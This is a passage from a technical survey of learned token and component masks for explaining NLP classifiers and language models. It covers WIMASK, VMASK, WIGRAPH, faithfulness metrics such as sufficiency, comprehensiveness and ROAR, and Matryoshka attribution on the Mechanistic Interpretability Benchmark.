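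A second problem, which remains even without W, is that a closed pair gate in WIMASK does not block any interaction inside the model. When every word gate is open and every pair gate is closed, each embedding passes through unchanged, so the result is exactly the original model, which can still combine "not" with "good" through attention. Opening a pair gate adds a message that the original model never received. GraphMask instead starts from the messages the network already sends and removes one when its gate is closed.

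Training may open a pair gate even when leaving it closed would preserve the prediction and avoid a penalty. One possible reason is that the word gates close at random during training. If the gate for "not" closes, the copy of its embedding inside "good" may preserve the prediction, so the pair gate serves as a backup. It may therefore open because "not" is important and "good" is a convenient place to store it, whether or not the two words interact in the sense defined earlier.

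One could check a high-scoring pair by measuring its interaction directly in the original model. The interaction could be zero for a pair that serves only as a backup.

### Agreement with the original model

Sekhon and colleagues tested WIMASK with BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure. One task was to classify sentences from film reviews (the dataset SST-2), and the other was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same (QQP). For each combination, they trained a separate word mask and pair mask, then measured how often the model with the layer gave the same label as the model without it:

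| Model | SST-2 | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.31% | 99.77% |
| RoBERTa | 97.36% | 99.66% |

The SST-2 figures are consistent with a set of 872 sentences, the size of the dataset's development set. If that set was used, the layer changed 6 of BERT's labels and 23 of RoBERTa's.

These results show that the layer changes few predictions, but not that the masks select the right words. The easiest way to reach 100% agreement is to open every word gate and close every pair gate, which hides nothing. To judge the masks, we would also need to know how much of the text they hide, which the agreement figures do not include. Keeping 99% of the labels would be evidence that a mask selects the right words if it hid 80% of the text's words, but not if it hid only "the" and a few commas.

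Information about a hidden word can also reach the model through neighbouring words, as it did for "not" in the example, and W may add evidence of its own. In both cases, agreement can be high even though the word scores are wrong. Agreement on labels also ignores changes in probability. If the layer lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.55 in every negative review, the labels for those reviews would still agree.

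Comparing the result with a random mask that has the same number of open gates would be more informative. A comparison with the layer's pair gates closed is also needed to separate the effect of hiding words from that of adding messages.

### 932 million pairs

BERT's vocabulary contains 30,522 tokens, so a mask with one gate for each ordered pair needs 30,522², or about 932 million, gates. That is more than eight times the roughly 109 million weights in the BERT classifier that Chen and Ji use. At four bytes each, the gates take up 3.7 gigabytes, and Adam's running averages take up about twice that amount in addition. If word order doesn't matter, about half as many gates are enough.

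The word mask is much smaller than the word-pair mask, and may be smaller than the main text of Sekhon and colleagues suggests. The main text gives each word its own parameter, but in the appendix a one-layer network computes the gate from the word's embedding, as in VMASK. This amortised mask takes only single words as input. Words with similar embeddings tend to get similar scores, and even a word that never occurred in training gets a score.

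Sekhon and colleagues do not explain how they handled so many pairs in WIMASK, but they do for WIGRAPH. With BERT and similar models, and for datasets with large vocabularies, they learn pair gates only for the 10,000 most frequent words. This reduces the matrix to 100 million gates, or 0.4 gigabytes. The code for that method, QData's *WIGRAPH* (2023), likewise uses stored counts of words and pairs to decide which ones to learn. WIMASK may use a similar selection, since the two methods come from largely the same group and share most of their design.

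Selecting words by frequency covers about a third of BERT's vocabulary but only 11% of its word pairs. The words left out are rare, but rare words can be important, as "craveable" was in VMASK. A pair without a gate has no score, which does not mean that the pair is unimportant.

Even among the selected pairs, most gates would never be trained on a small dataset, because the loss for a text includes only the gates of pairs that occur in it. In the version of SST-2 that Chen and Ji use, the training set has 6,920 sentences of 19 words on average. A 19-word sentence contains 171 pairs, so the whole set contains roughly 1.2 million, counting repeats. Ten thousand words form 50 million unordered pairs, so at least 97% of the gates would keep their initial scores. A table of pair scores should include only pairs that occurred in training, preferably many times.

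### One score for every sentence

A mask for the whole vocabulary gives each word one score, averaged over very different uses. "Moving" matters in a film review and hardly at all in "the moving company in this story", but both uses get the same gate. The average also doesn't show how often a word matters. Suppose masking "moving" raises the cross-entropy by 0.5 in one of every hundred sentences and has no effect in the others. The average effect is 0.005, which gives a score of 0.99. A word gets the same score if masking it raises the cross-entropy by 0.005 in every sentence.

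Pair gates restore some of the context. Sekhon and colleagues show this with a review that calls a work "not nearly good as any of it's influences". The word mask in one version of WIGRAPH selected "good" as important but left out "not", so the list of important words alone would give the wrong impression of the review. The pair mask had an open gate between the two words, so the layer added "not" to the vector of "good".

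But a pair gate depends only on which two words occur, regardless of their positions. "Not" and "good" get the same message in "not good" as in "not a comedy, but a good film", where "not" applies to "a comedy". In a task with two texts, the gate for "guitar" and "banjo" is the same whether the words are in one sentence or in different ones. There is no separate gate for effects that need three words, such as "not very good".

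Sharing one score across all sentences should make WIMASK's scores much less prone to hindsight bias than a mask fitted to one review. As with DiffMask at the embedding layer, the gate for "moving" cannot depend on whether "funny" is in the same review. A tester can also look up the scores for a new sentence without training anything.

### Training the classifier with the mask

WIMASK combines ideas from VMASK and WIGRAPH, two methods that train the classifier together with the mask. VMASK came first and used only word gates. WIGRAPH was published after WIMASK and made the pair gates the main part.

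| | VMASK | WIMASK | WIGRAPH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word gates | yes | yes | optional |
| Pair gates | no | yes | yes |
| Classifier's weights | trained with the mask | fixed | trained with the mask |
| Training target | true labels | the model's own predictions | true labels |

In VMASK and WIGRAPH, the embeddings stay fixed but the later layers change. The scores therefore describe the new classifier, not the earlier one.

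#### VMASK

Chen and Ji tested VMASK with a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT on seven datasets. VMASK was more accurate than the unmodified classifier in all 21 combinations. The largest gain was 2.6 percentage points, for the convolutional network on a five-label film review dataset. The smallest gain was for BERT on SST-2, from 92.25% to 92.26%, which is less than one of the 1,821 test sentences.

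The gain may also depend on the model. In later tests by Sekhon and colleagues, which included RoBERTa and a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, VMASK was less accurate than the unmodified classifier in 9 of 24 combinations. On film reviews with five labels, it lowered DistilBERT's accuracy from 51.31% to 48.01%.

Chen and Ji were more interested in whether the new classifiers are easier to explain. They used LIME to find the five most important words in each text and removed them. For BERT on SST-2, this lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 47 percentage points with VMASK and 36 without it. They take the larger drop as a sign of better interpretability. It suggests that the new classifier relies more heavily on a few words, which makes a short explanation more accurate but may also make the classifier easier to mislead.

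In another test, they kept only the words with the highest VMASK scores. With the top two words of each text, the convolutional and recurrent networks gave the same label as for the full text about 80% of the time, even on film reviews averaging 268 words. BERT did worse and improved only slowly as they added words, perhaps because it uses more of the context. A list of important words may therefore describe a simple network much better than a Transformer, which is a reason to be cautious about WIMASK.

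#### WIGRAPH

Sekhon and colleagues tested WIGRAPH on six datasets with a recurrent network, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They report higher accuracy than the unmodified classifier in 22 of the 24 combinations of dataset and model, equal accuracy in one and lower in one. Most gains on the three Transformers were below one percentage point. For each combination, they report the better of two WIGRAPH versions, with and without word gates, which gives WIGRAPH an advantage because the unmodified classifier has only one version.

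Two of the gains, both for RoBERTa, are doubtful. The main results give 55.52% on the five-label film reviews and 94.75% on SST-2, both slightly above the unmodified classifier. But a separate comparison of the two versions gives at most 54.52% and 94.45%, which would put both results below the unmodified classifier.

Adding word gates to the pair gates brought no clear benefit. Pair gates alone were more accurate in 17 of the 24 combinations on the test sets, and Sekhon and colleagues recommend them for most uses because they need fewer parameters. When they removed the words that LIME ranked highest, DistilBERT's average drop in probability on SST-2 was 44 percentage points with pair gates alone, 42 without any mask, and 36 with both kinds of gate. WIMASK uses both kinds for a different aim, but these results give no reason to assume that the two masks improve each other.

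Sekhon and colleagues also checked whether the pair scores just reflect how often two words occur together. They found weak negative correlations, between −0.09 and −0.12, and concluded that the layer learns something beyond frequency. But the penalty on open gates could produce a negative correlation alone. It lowers a pair's gate each time the pair occurs, so frequent pairs would end up with lower scores than rare pairs, whose scores training barely changes.

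A more direct test compared classifiers that kept only the highest-scoring pairs with classifiers that used no pairs. Keeping the top pairs improved accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations, by at most 1.74 percentage points. For BERT on long film reviews, accuracy was 92.48% with the full pair mask, 85.62% with no pairs, and 85.67% with only the top pairs. The pairs as a whole raised that classifier's accuracy, but their scores did not identify which ones were responsible. For RoBERTa on the same reviews, accuracy was higher with only the top pairs (90.02%) than with the full mask (88.21%).

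## How can we tell whether a mask shows what the model uses?

Most evaluations of a mask delete tokens from the text and record how far the prediction moves. The two standard scores both use f, the probability that the model gives to the label it originally predicted:

- sufficiency = f(full text) − f(only the kept tokens), where lower is better
- comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the kept tokens), where higher is better

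In the film review with two adjectives, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if either adjective is present and 0.50 if both are missing. Four masks for that review score as follows:

| Tokens kept | f, kept tokens only | f, kept tokens removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "funny" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| "funny" and "moving" | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |
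| "film" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |
| all six words | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |

Keeping every word gives the best score on both tests, so the scores only mean something for masks of a given size. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, average sufficiency over masks that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and comprehensiveness over masks that remove those shares. (Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency, so it is worth checking before comparing published numbers.)

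A mask trained to preserve the output with few open gates should do well on sufficiency, because the test measures what the mask was trained to do. A perfect sufficiency score for "funny" therefore does not rule out hindsight bias about "moving". A comprehensiveness test reveals the missing word here, but it is no longer an independent check if the mask is also trained for comprehensiveness.

Sufficiency can be negative. On a dataset about clinical trials, the best masks Hase and colleagues found made a BERT classifier about 21 percentage points more confident than the full text did.

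### Inputs unlike the training data

Both scores depend on how the model handles damaged text, such as a review with nine tenths of its words blanked out. Ordinary training includes no text like this, so the doubt about zeros applies to every deletion score. The probability may fall because the input is strange rather than because evidence was removed.

Hase and colleagues think this objection needs a stronger argument. They say that, for a particular trained model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the prediction to change. Their concern is where the model's reaction came from. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, we replace the only word with BERT's mask symbol and compare the two outputs. Every explanation then depends on the output for the mask symbol, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. That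 output comes largely from the starting weights and training settings, but readers expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data.

How tokens are removed affects the model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and compared how much five removal methods lowered accuracy. Replacing tokens with the mask symbol and blocking all attention to them lowered it least. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask symbol did. Averaging the predictions over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although its inputs look the most like real text. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how strange the altered inputs are to the model, since substitute words can also introduce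 misleading evidence.

Their remedy is to make damaged text familiar to the classifier by adding to every training batch a copy of each text with random tokens removed and the label unchanged. This lowered test accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, it also lowered the best comprehensiveness that a random search could find from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues explain such drops by arguing that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find tokens whose removal sends the confidence to an extreme. Another possible reason is that a classifier trained on fragments learns to rely on more words. The remedy produces a new classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

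Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that the scores may have little to do with the explanations. They add a wrapper that detects whether an input is a full text, the kept tokens alone, or the text without them. The wrapper passes full texts to the original classifier, but it returns a probability of 1 for the predicted label when given the kept tokens alone and 0 when given the text without them. On film reviews explained by attention weights, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89, while the F1 score on full reviews stayed at 92.4. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with a wrapper, higher than the 0.38 that the best method scored without one.

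Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, and Hsia and colleagues trained a separate one for each method. Their result is a strong reason not to compare scores between models, but a weaker reason not to compare two masks on the same unmodified model.

### A learned mask against random search

Hase and colleagues also tested a learned mask, which they call Gradient Search. It fits Gumbel-softmax gates to one text at a time. They compared it with a random search, which draws masks of the allowed size, computes the test score of each and keeps the best. Each method had the same budget, typically 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. The scores for ordinary BERT classifiers, in percentage points, were:

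| Dataset | Sufficiency, learned mask | Sufficiency, random search | Comprehensiveness, learned mask | Comprehensiveness, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 17.55 | −1.54 | 53.15 | 87.36 |
| BoolQ | 5.12 | −0.58 | 30.04 | 55.78 |
| Evidence Inference | −10.57 | −17.05 | 31.73 | 42.81 |
| FEVER | 0.66 | −1.51 | 19.26 | 32.47 |
| MultiRC | −0.09 | −7.42 | 20.16 | 35.29 |

The learned mask did worse in every comparison, including on the classifiers trained with damaged text. A local search, which starts from random masks and keeps any change that improves the score, did better than both in every case.

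Random search has an advantage here because it optimizes the test score directly. Longer training or hard concrete gates might also have helped the learned mask. But the comparison only measures how well each method finds high-scoring sets of tokens, so the winning method could still leave out "moving".

### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deal with unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on the damaged data. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

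1. Rank the inputs of every example by importance.
2. Remove the top-ranked share from the training and test examples.
3. Train a new model on what is left, and repeat this five times to average out chance.
4. Measure the accuracy. The further it falls, the more informative the removed inputs were.

They checked the test on artificial data, removing the useless inputs first. Accuracy stayed level until the informative inputs began to go, at 75%.

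Hsia and colleagues point out that ROAR tests a retrained model, which is no longer the one we wanted to explain. ROAR measures how much information the removed inputs carried for a model that can adapt to their absence. If we remove "funny" from every review, the new classifier can learn to rely on "moving" instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, even if the original classifier relied on "funny" alone. Hooker and colleagues themselves note that when inputs are fully redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed.

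*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts ROAR to text by repeatedly removing the highest-ranked tokens, retraining the model, and ranking the remaining tokens again. "Moving" can therefore rise to the top once "funny" is gone. A method counts as faithful if its removals lower performance more than random removals do, averaged over five seeds. This was practical for a recurrent network and for RoBERTa, but according to the paper, it is likely to be difficult for large language models, which are harder to fine-tune.

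ROAR can also favour some explanations for their shape. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on small photographs. With integrated gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Extremal perturbations, a method that learns a mask for each image, did much better and slightly outperformed two methods based on the information bottleneck. But after the researchers smoothed the maps from one of these two methods, that method performed about as well as extremal perturbations. Smoothing adds no information about the model, so part of the learned mask's lead probably came from its smooth shapes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

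### Encoding the answer

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained model can detect where pixels are missing. If those positions depend on the label, the model can also use them to predict the label.

Jethani and colleagues, in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that some masks tend towards exactly this. Their proof concerns methods that, like L2X, train a second model together with the mask predictor. For a film review, the two could cooperate like this:

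- The mask predictor reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive.
- If it is, the mask keeps only the first word. If not, it keeps only the second.
- The second model looks at which position is open and outputs the label, whatever the word there is.

This pair is as accurate as the mask predictor's own classification and keeps a single token. If training penalises every kept token, the code incurs a smaller penalty than any real explanation that needs two or more tokens. According to the proof, the best solution keeps at most one input whenever the inputs fully determine the label and there are at least as many inputs as labels. L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from one pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image.

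The same freedom lets a mask leave out inputs that determine which others matter. For a patient with chest pain, a heart scan may be informative if a blood test for heart injury is abnormal, while a chest X-ray is more useful if the test is normal. A mask that keeps the scan for patients with abnormal results and the X-ray for the rest reveals the blood result without keeping it. On three artificial datasets with an input of this kind, L2X kept that input in 24%, 31% and 62% of cases.

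To detect these codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on examples in which each input has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because the inputs are hidden at random, the pattern of hidden inputs says nothing about the label, and EVAL-X can't learn a code from it. EVAL-X then predicts the label from the inputs that the mask kept. When L2X kept a single pixel per image, EVAL-X's accuracy was 11.4%, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. Its accuracy was 86.7% with their own method, REAL-X, which trains the mask predictor with a model of this kind. ROAR might not detect these codes, because its retrained model can learn them.

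Hsia and colleagues reply that a code can pass this check too. Their code highlights the words in the review that are most typical, in the training data, of the classifier's predicted label, and uses nothing else about the classifier. With ten words per review, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, against 92.5% for the full text, so the code passed under their 10% limit. With one or five words, it failed. The words it chose were real evidence for the label, so the evaluator correctly scored them as informative. EVAL-X therefore measures whether the kept words support a label, but not whether the classifier used them.

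Methods that keep the original model fixed make codes harder to learn, because the model isn't trained to decode them. However, these methods have to run the model on unfamiliar inputs. Any trainable part between the mask and the model, such as the matrix W in WIMASK, makes codes easier to learn again.

### The impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on a large family of importance scores. It covers methods with two properties:

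- Complete: the scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline.
- Linear: if the model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns how a small change to one input affects the output, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan.

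Suppose a model f has a single input x, with value 1 and baseline 0. Completeness then fixes the score of x at f(1) − f(0). Now take three models with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, whose outputs near x = 1 rise with x in the first, fall in the second and stay flat in the third. In all three, x gets a score of 1, so we cannot tell from the score what a small increase in x would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs and to any two local behaviours we might want to tell apart. They assume only that the model is flexible enough to behave differently outside the local region, as neural networks are. In the worst case, no rule based on the score can tell the two behaviours apart better than guessing. In their experiments, Shapley values and integrated gradients also came close to guessing on most of the eight datasets (five tabular and three image). Plain gradients and LIME sometimes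 did much better on the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

The theorem assumes that an input can take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover a token that is either present or absent. A similar problem can still occur with such tokens, as in the earlier example where "good" in "not good" had a positive Shapley value.

The theorem doesn't cover learned masks because their scores don't have to add up to the total that completeness requires. In the film review, gate scores of 1 for "funny" and 0 for "moving" sum to 1, but completeness would require 0.45. Arora and colleagues make this argument for their own mask, which only ranks a model's components, so adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. They also cite Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define a task precisely and optimise for it directly, which is done for a mask by training it on a loss.

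Learned masks may still be unreliable even though the theorem does not cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues list them among the methods that often work better in practice, but add that nobody has established mathematically when they are reliable. A mask is also trained only for the objective in its loss. If that objective was to find the words that preserve the label, we cannot tell from the gates whether changing "moving" to "dull" would reverse it. We can test that directly by making the change and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs of this kind will work, but the number can be large. For ten pixels and a model whose output changes only gradually, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect with more than 90% probability.

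### Tests with known answers

We can test an explanation if we already know what the model relies on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. They plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that reveals the label, confirm that the trained classifier uses it, and check whether an importance method ranks that word near the top. Comparing explanations with human annotations cannot replace this test, because it only measures how plausible the explanations are to people.

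Confirming that the model uses the shortcut is essential. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules in the prompts of five decision models, using 86 test cases. The smallest model followed the rules 33.7% of the time, and the largest 96.5%. The smallest always followed some simple either-or rules but failed on rules that required two conditions at once. A low importance score for a planted word would therefore often have been correct for the smallest model.

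Grammar can also suggest which words matter. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset in which the model has to choose a verb form that agrees with the subject, so an explanation should point to the subject. This expected answer is less certain than a confirmed shortcut, because a model could choose the right form using another word that matches the subject in number.

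*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used Shapley-type and gradient methods to score internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on pairs of sentences with known differences in sentiment. The scores located inserted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.792, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For deleted sentiment, the AUROC was 0.520, so the methods were almost useless for detecting that something was missing.

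Among tests of learned masks where the correct answer is known, the small counting tasks described earlier still give the clearest results, which favoured shared predictors over masks fitted to one example. Among newer methods, the mask of Arora and colleagues ranks first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. That ranking measures how well the chosen internal components preserve a model's behaviour, which is a form of sufficiency. It is good evidence that masks can find sufficient components in large models, but only indirect evidence that they would find a planted word.

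### Checks for a new mask

Fitting the mask to the same model with different random seeds can reveal redundancy. If "funny" scores 1 and "moving" 0 in half of the runs, and the reverse in the others, either word is enough. Averaging the scores to 0.5 each would hide this, so it helps to check which words replace each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for models with strongly correlated inputs, where no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging over many models makes the scores stable, but they no longer rank the correlated inputs against each other. Even when the seeds agree, the result may still depend on the loss and replacement value, which are the same in every run.

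If a token scores high when masked tokens are replaced with zeros but low when they are replaced with the mask symbol, the high score may come from the model's reaction to zeros. It is best to refit the mask with each replacement value and to test each mask with a value not used to train it.

A mask should be compared with random masks of the same size, because a score that looks good by itself may be no better than chance. When Hsia and colleagues kept a random 10% of the words in film reviews, the classifier's confidence in its original label fell by only 0.06. Keeping the top 10% by attention weight lowered it by 0.11, and keeping the top 10% by integrated gradients lowered it by 0.08, so both methods did worse than random selection. Since a learned mask is found by searching, it should also beat the best of many random masks, drawn using the same number of model runs as its training.

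## How are learned masks used to explain large language models?

A classifier outputs a few probabilities, whereas a large language model writes its answer one token at a time. To explain a whole answer, a method needs a single number that a mask can try to preserve. Most methods use the probability of the exact answer Y, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, given the input X:

p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) · p(y₂ | X, y₁) · p(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) · …

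One run of the model on the finished text gives all the factors, but their product depends strongly on length. If masking lowers every token's probability from 0.9 to 0.8, a one-token answer becomes 11% less likely and a 50-token answer about 360 times less likely. A fixed margin, like the one De Cao and colleagues set for classifiers, would therefore be far stricter for long answers. The probability can also collapse while the content stays the same, for example if the masked model would write "It was 21 yards" instead of "21 yards". Explaining one sentence of the answer at a time, and treating everything the model wrote before it as part of the input, reduces the effect of length.

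The larger obstacle is computation, because each training step of a mask takes a forward and a backward pass through the model. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) timed Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Their figures imply that a backward pass takes roughly four times as long as a forward pass, so fitting a mask to a single answer in 500 steps would take at least as long as 2,000 forward passes. Training is easier to justify when one mask can serve a whole task. The masks below that researchers train by gradient descent are all of this kind, and they cover the model's internal parts. To explain a single prompt, researchers instead remove pieces of it at random or learn to predict the effect of removing them.

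### Masks on internal parts

An early mask of this kind selected neurons, the single numbers in a network's internal vectors. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, trained it on a small recurrent language model with 1,300 neurons. They looked for the smallest set of neurons whose values they could replace to make a singular verb plural or a plural verb singular. Changing five neurons only at the subject of the sentence flipped the verb in 88.8% of cases. Finding such a set took half an hour with hard concrete gates and 3.6 to 5.2 hours with REINFORCE.

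When they replaced the values at every word, three neurons appeared in all 25 training runs, and two others appeared in 56% and 44% of the runs. Those shares add up to 100%, as they would if each run needed one of the two and selected it at random. The two neurons would then be redundant in the same way as "funny" and "moving" in the film review.

### Matryoshka attribution

With hard concrete gates, a user who wants the 5, 50 and 500 most important parts has to train at least three masks. Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns one ranking for all sizes. It is named after Russian nesting dolls.

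The training data are pairs of prompts that call for different next words. One prompt might be "Anna met Ben, and Ben gave a flower to", which calls for "Anna". In its counterpart, the names have changed places. The method works as follows:

1. Give each of the n parts a score sᵢ of 0.
2. Draw a pair of prompts and a budget k, which is a whole number from 1 to n − 1, each equally likely.
3. Find the constant c for which the gates zᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ + c) add up to k. The sum rises with c, so it is enough to start with a wide interval and keep halving it.
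4. Run the fixed model on the first prompt. Multiply each part's output by zᵢ, and add (1 − zᵢ) times the output the same part had on the counterpart.
5. Compute a loss that is low when the model strongly prefers the first prompt's word to the counterpart's word. Adjust the scores by gradient descent and return to step 2.

Step 3 is the sigmoid top-k mask. With four parts whose scores have reached 3, 1, −1 and −3, the gates are:

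| Part | Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.706 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| B | 1 | 0.246 | 0.731 | 0.958 |
| C | −1 | 0.042 | 0.269 | 0.754 |
| D | −3 | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.294 |
| Constant c | | −2.12 | 0 | 2.12 |

Each column adds up to its budget, and every gate opens further as the budget grows. After training, a user can keep A and B if there is room for two parts, or add C if there is room for three, without retraining.

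A part's score depends on how much opening its gate lowers the loss compared with the other parts. Suppose the first budget is 2, so that all four gates start at 0.5, and that opening the gates of A, B, C and D would change the loss at rates of −1, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.2. The average rate is −0.4. The gradient for each score is the part's rate minus this average, multiplied by z(1 − z), which is 0.25 here. With a learning rate of 1, the new scores are 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The score of C falls even though opening C lowers the loss, because C helps less than the average part. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that a part is useless or harmful. Adding 10 to every score would leave the gates unchanged, since c would fall by 10.

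Later in training, the average gives more weight to gates near 0.5. For k = 2 in the table, z(1 − z) is 0.20 for B and C but 0.05 for A and D, so this step mainly determines which parts fall just inside the budget. Other budgets determine the order elsewhere in the ranking.

#### What the ranking can miss

A single ranking assumes that the best small set is always contained in the best larger set, which isn't always true. Suppose B and C achieve a lot together but nothing separately, while A alone achieves a little. The best single part is then A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking can produce both. To test how much this matters in practice, Arora and colleagues trained two older kinds of mask separately at several sizes, with nothing forcing the sets to nest. The sets mostly nested anyway, so the assumption does little harm on these tasks. On average, 97% of the parts in a smaller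 set also belonged to the larger one for the first kind of mask, and 90% for the second, which used hard concrete gates. The lowest average for any task and model was 80%.

The replacement value also affects the ranking. A closed gate replaces a part's output with its output on the counterpart prompt, which is a more natural input for the rest of the model than zeros. But some parts do the same thing on both prompts, such as detecting that the next word must be a name. Replacing their output changes nothing, so they rank low even if the model could not answer without them.

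The gates are never exactly 0 or 1 during training, so they have the leak that hard concrete gates prevent. Arora and colleagues tested a version that runs the model with gates of exactly 0 or 1 and uses the smooth gates only to compute the gradient. It did slightly worse than the smooth gates when masking whole components (an average score of 1.96 against 2.06) and slightly better when masking connections between components (6.88 against 6.59). The leak apparently does little harm, perhaps because the budget changes at every step, so no part can depend on a nearly closed gate for long.

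### The benchmark result

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well a method finds the internal parts that produce a model's behaviour. It covers 12 combinations of task and model. The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks include choosing the right name as above, addition and subtraction, and multiple-choice questions. Each task requires the model to rank one next word above another, so the benchmark does not cover whole answers.

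For each method, the benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts, replaces the rest with their values from the counterpart prompt, and measures how strongly the model still prefers the right word. This preference is scaled so that 0 matches the model with every part replaced and 1 matches the full model. The final score is the area under the curve of the scaled preference as the share of parts kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. Arora and colleagues report that Matryoshka attribution leads the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

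A selection that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected parts favour the right word far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because the method has removed parts that favour the other word. The training loss rewards this. The image masks of Schulz and colleagues had a similar bias towards removing evidence against a class.

Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the metric. The preference has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide poor ones at others. The area also depends mostly on large selections. Half of it lies between 50% and 100% of the parts, and a random ranking gets about 0.25 just because the curve has to end at 1.

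They therefore add a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the model still prefers the right word and gives small selections much more weight. On the validation data for connections, Matryoshka attribution averages 0.83, compared with 0.93 for a version of integrated gradients. Drawing small budgets more often during training raises its compactness above 0.9 but lowers the main score from 6.59 to 6.29. The choice of budgets thus depends on which selections matter. For someone who plans to inspect a dozen parts by hand, compactness matters more than the leaderboard.

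#### Costs and variation

For whole components, Matryoshka attribution takes 500 training steps with one backward pass each, while the older masks take 3,000 steps. The fairer comparison with a full ranking is to train the older masks at many sizes, which takes about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka attribution and still gives lower scores. For connections, Matryoshka attribution takes 5,000 steps, the same number as training an older mask called Edge Pruning at a single size. Some gradient methods need only 100 to 1,000 backward passes.

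The training appears to be worthwhile. In expectation, the first step of plain gradient descent gives the same ranking as a weighted form of integrated gradients. A version without learning scored 1.33 on components, about the same as ordinary integrated gradients (1.30), while full training scored 2.06.

Most scores barely changed across three random seeds. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on a set of difficult science questions, where the main reported run scored 2.99 but the three runs averaged 2.50.

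#### Components and tokens

An "edge" in the benchmark joins two model components, such as an attention head in one layer and a head in a later layer, unlike the token pairs in earlier sections. Its score doesn't depend on which tokens the heads are processing. The component setting likewise gives each head one score for the whole prompt, and it treats the entire input as a single component.

Arora and colleagues added three settings that score tokens separately. The first scores each neuron of the small networks between attention layers at each token. The second also scores the attention heads at each token. The third replaces the neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a layer's activity into many parts, few of which are active at once. On eight grammar and arithmetic tasks, the neuron version averaged 6.2 on the main measure, compared with 1.5 for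 integrated gradients, which was again slightly ahead on compactness, with 0.60 against 0.56.

Even in these settings, each score belongs to a neuron at a position, so a reader who wants to know which word mattered has to combine thousands of scores. Each score also covers a whole dataset, so the prompts presumably need to have the same kind of word at the same position. This suits a template such as "Anna met Ben" but not the questions people ask a chatbot.

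The rankings are more useful for comparing tasks. A ranking learned on one arithmetic task often worked on another. The same two attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B were near the top of the rankings for subtraction, addition and a task about months, so an analyst could study those two before the other thousand or so.

### Attribution to the prompt

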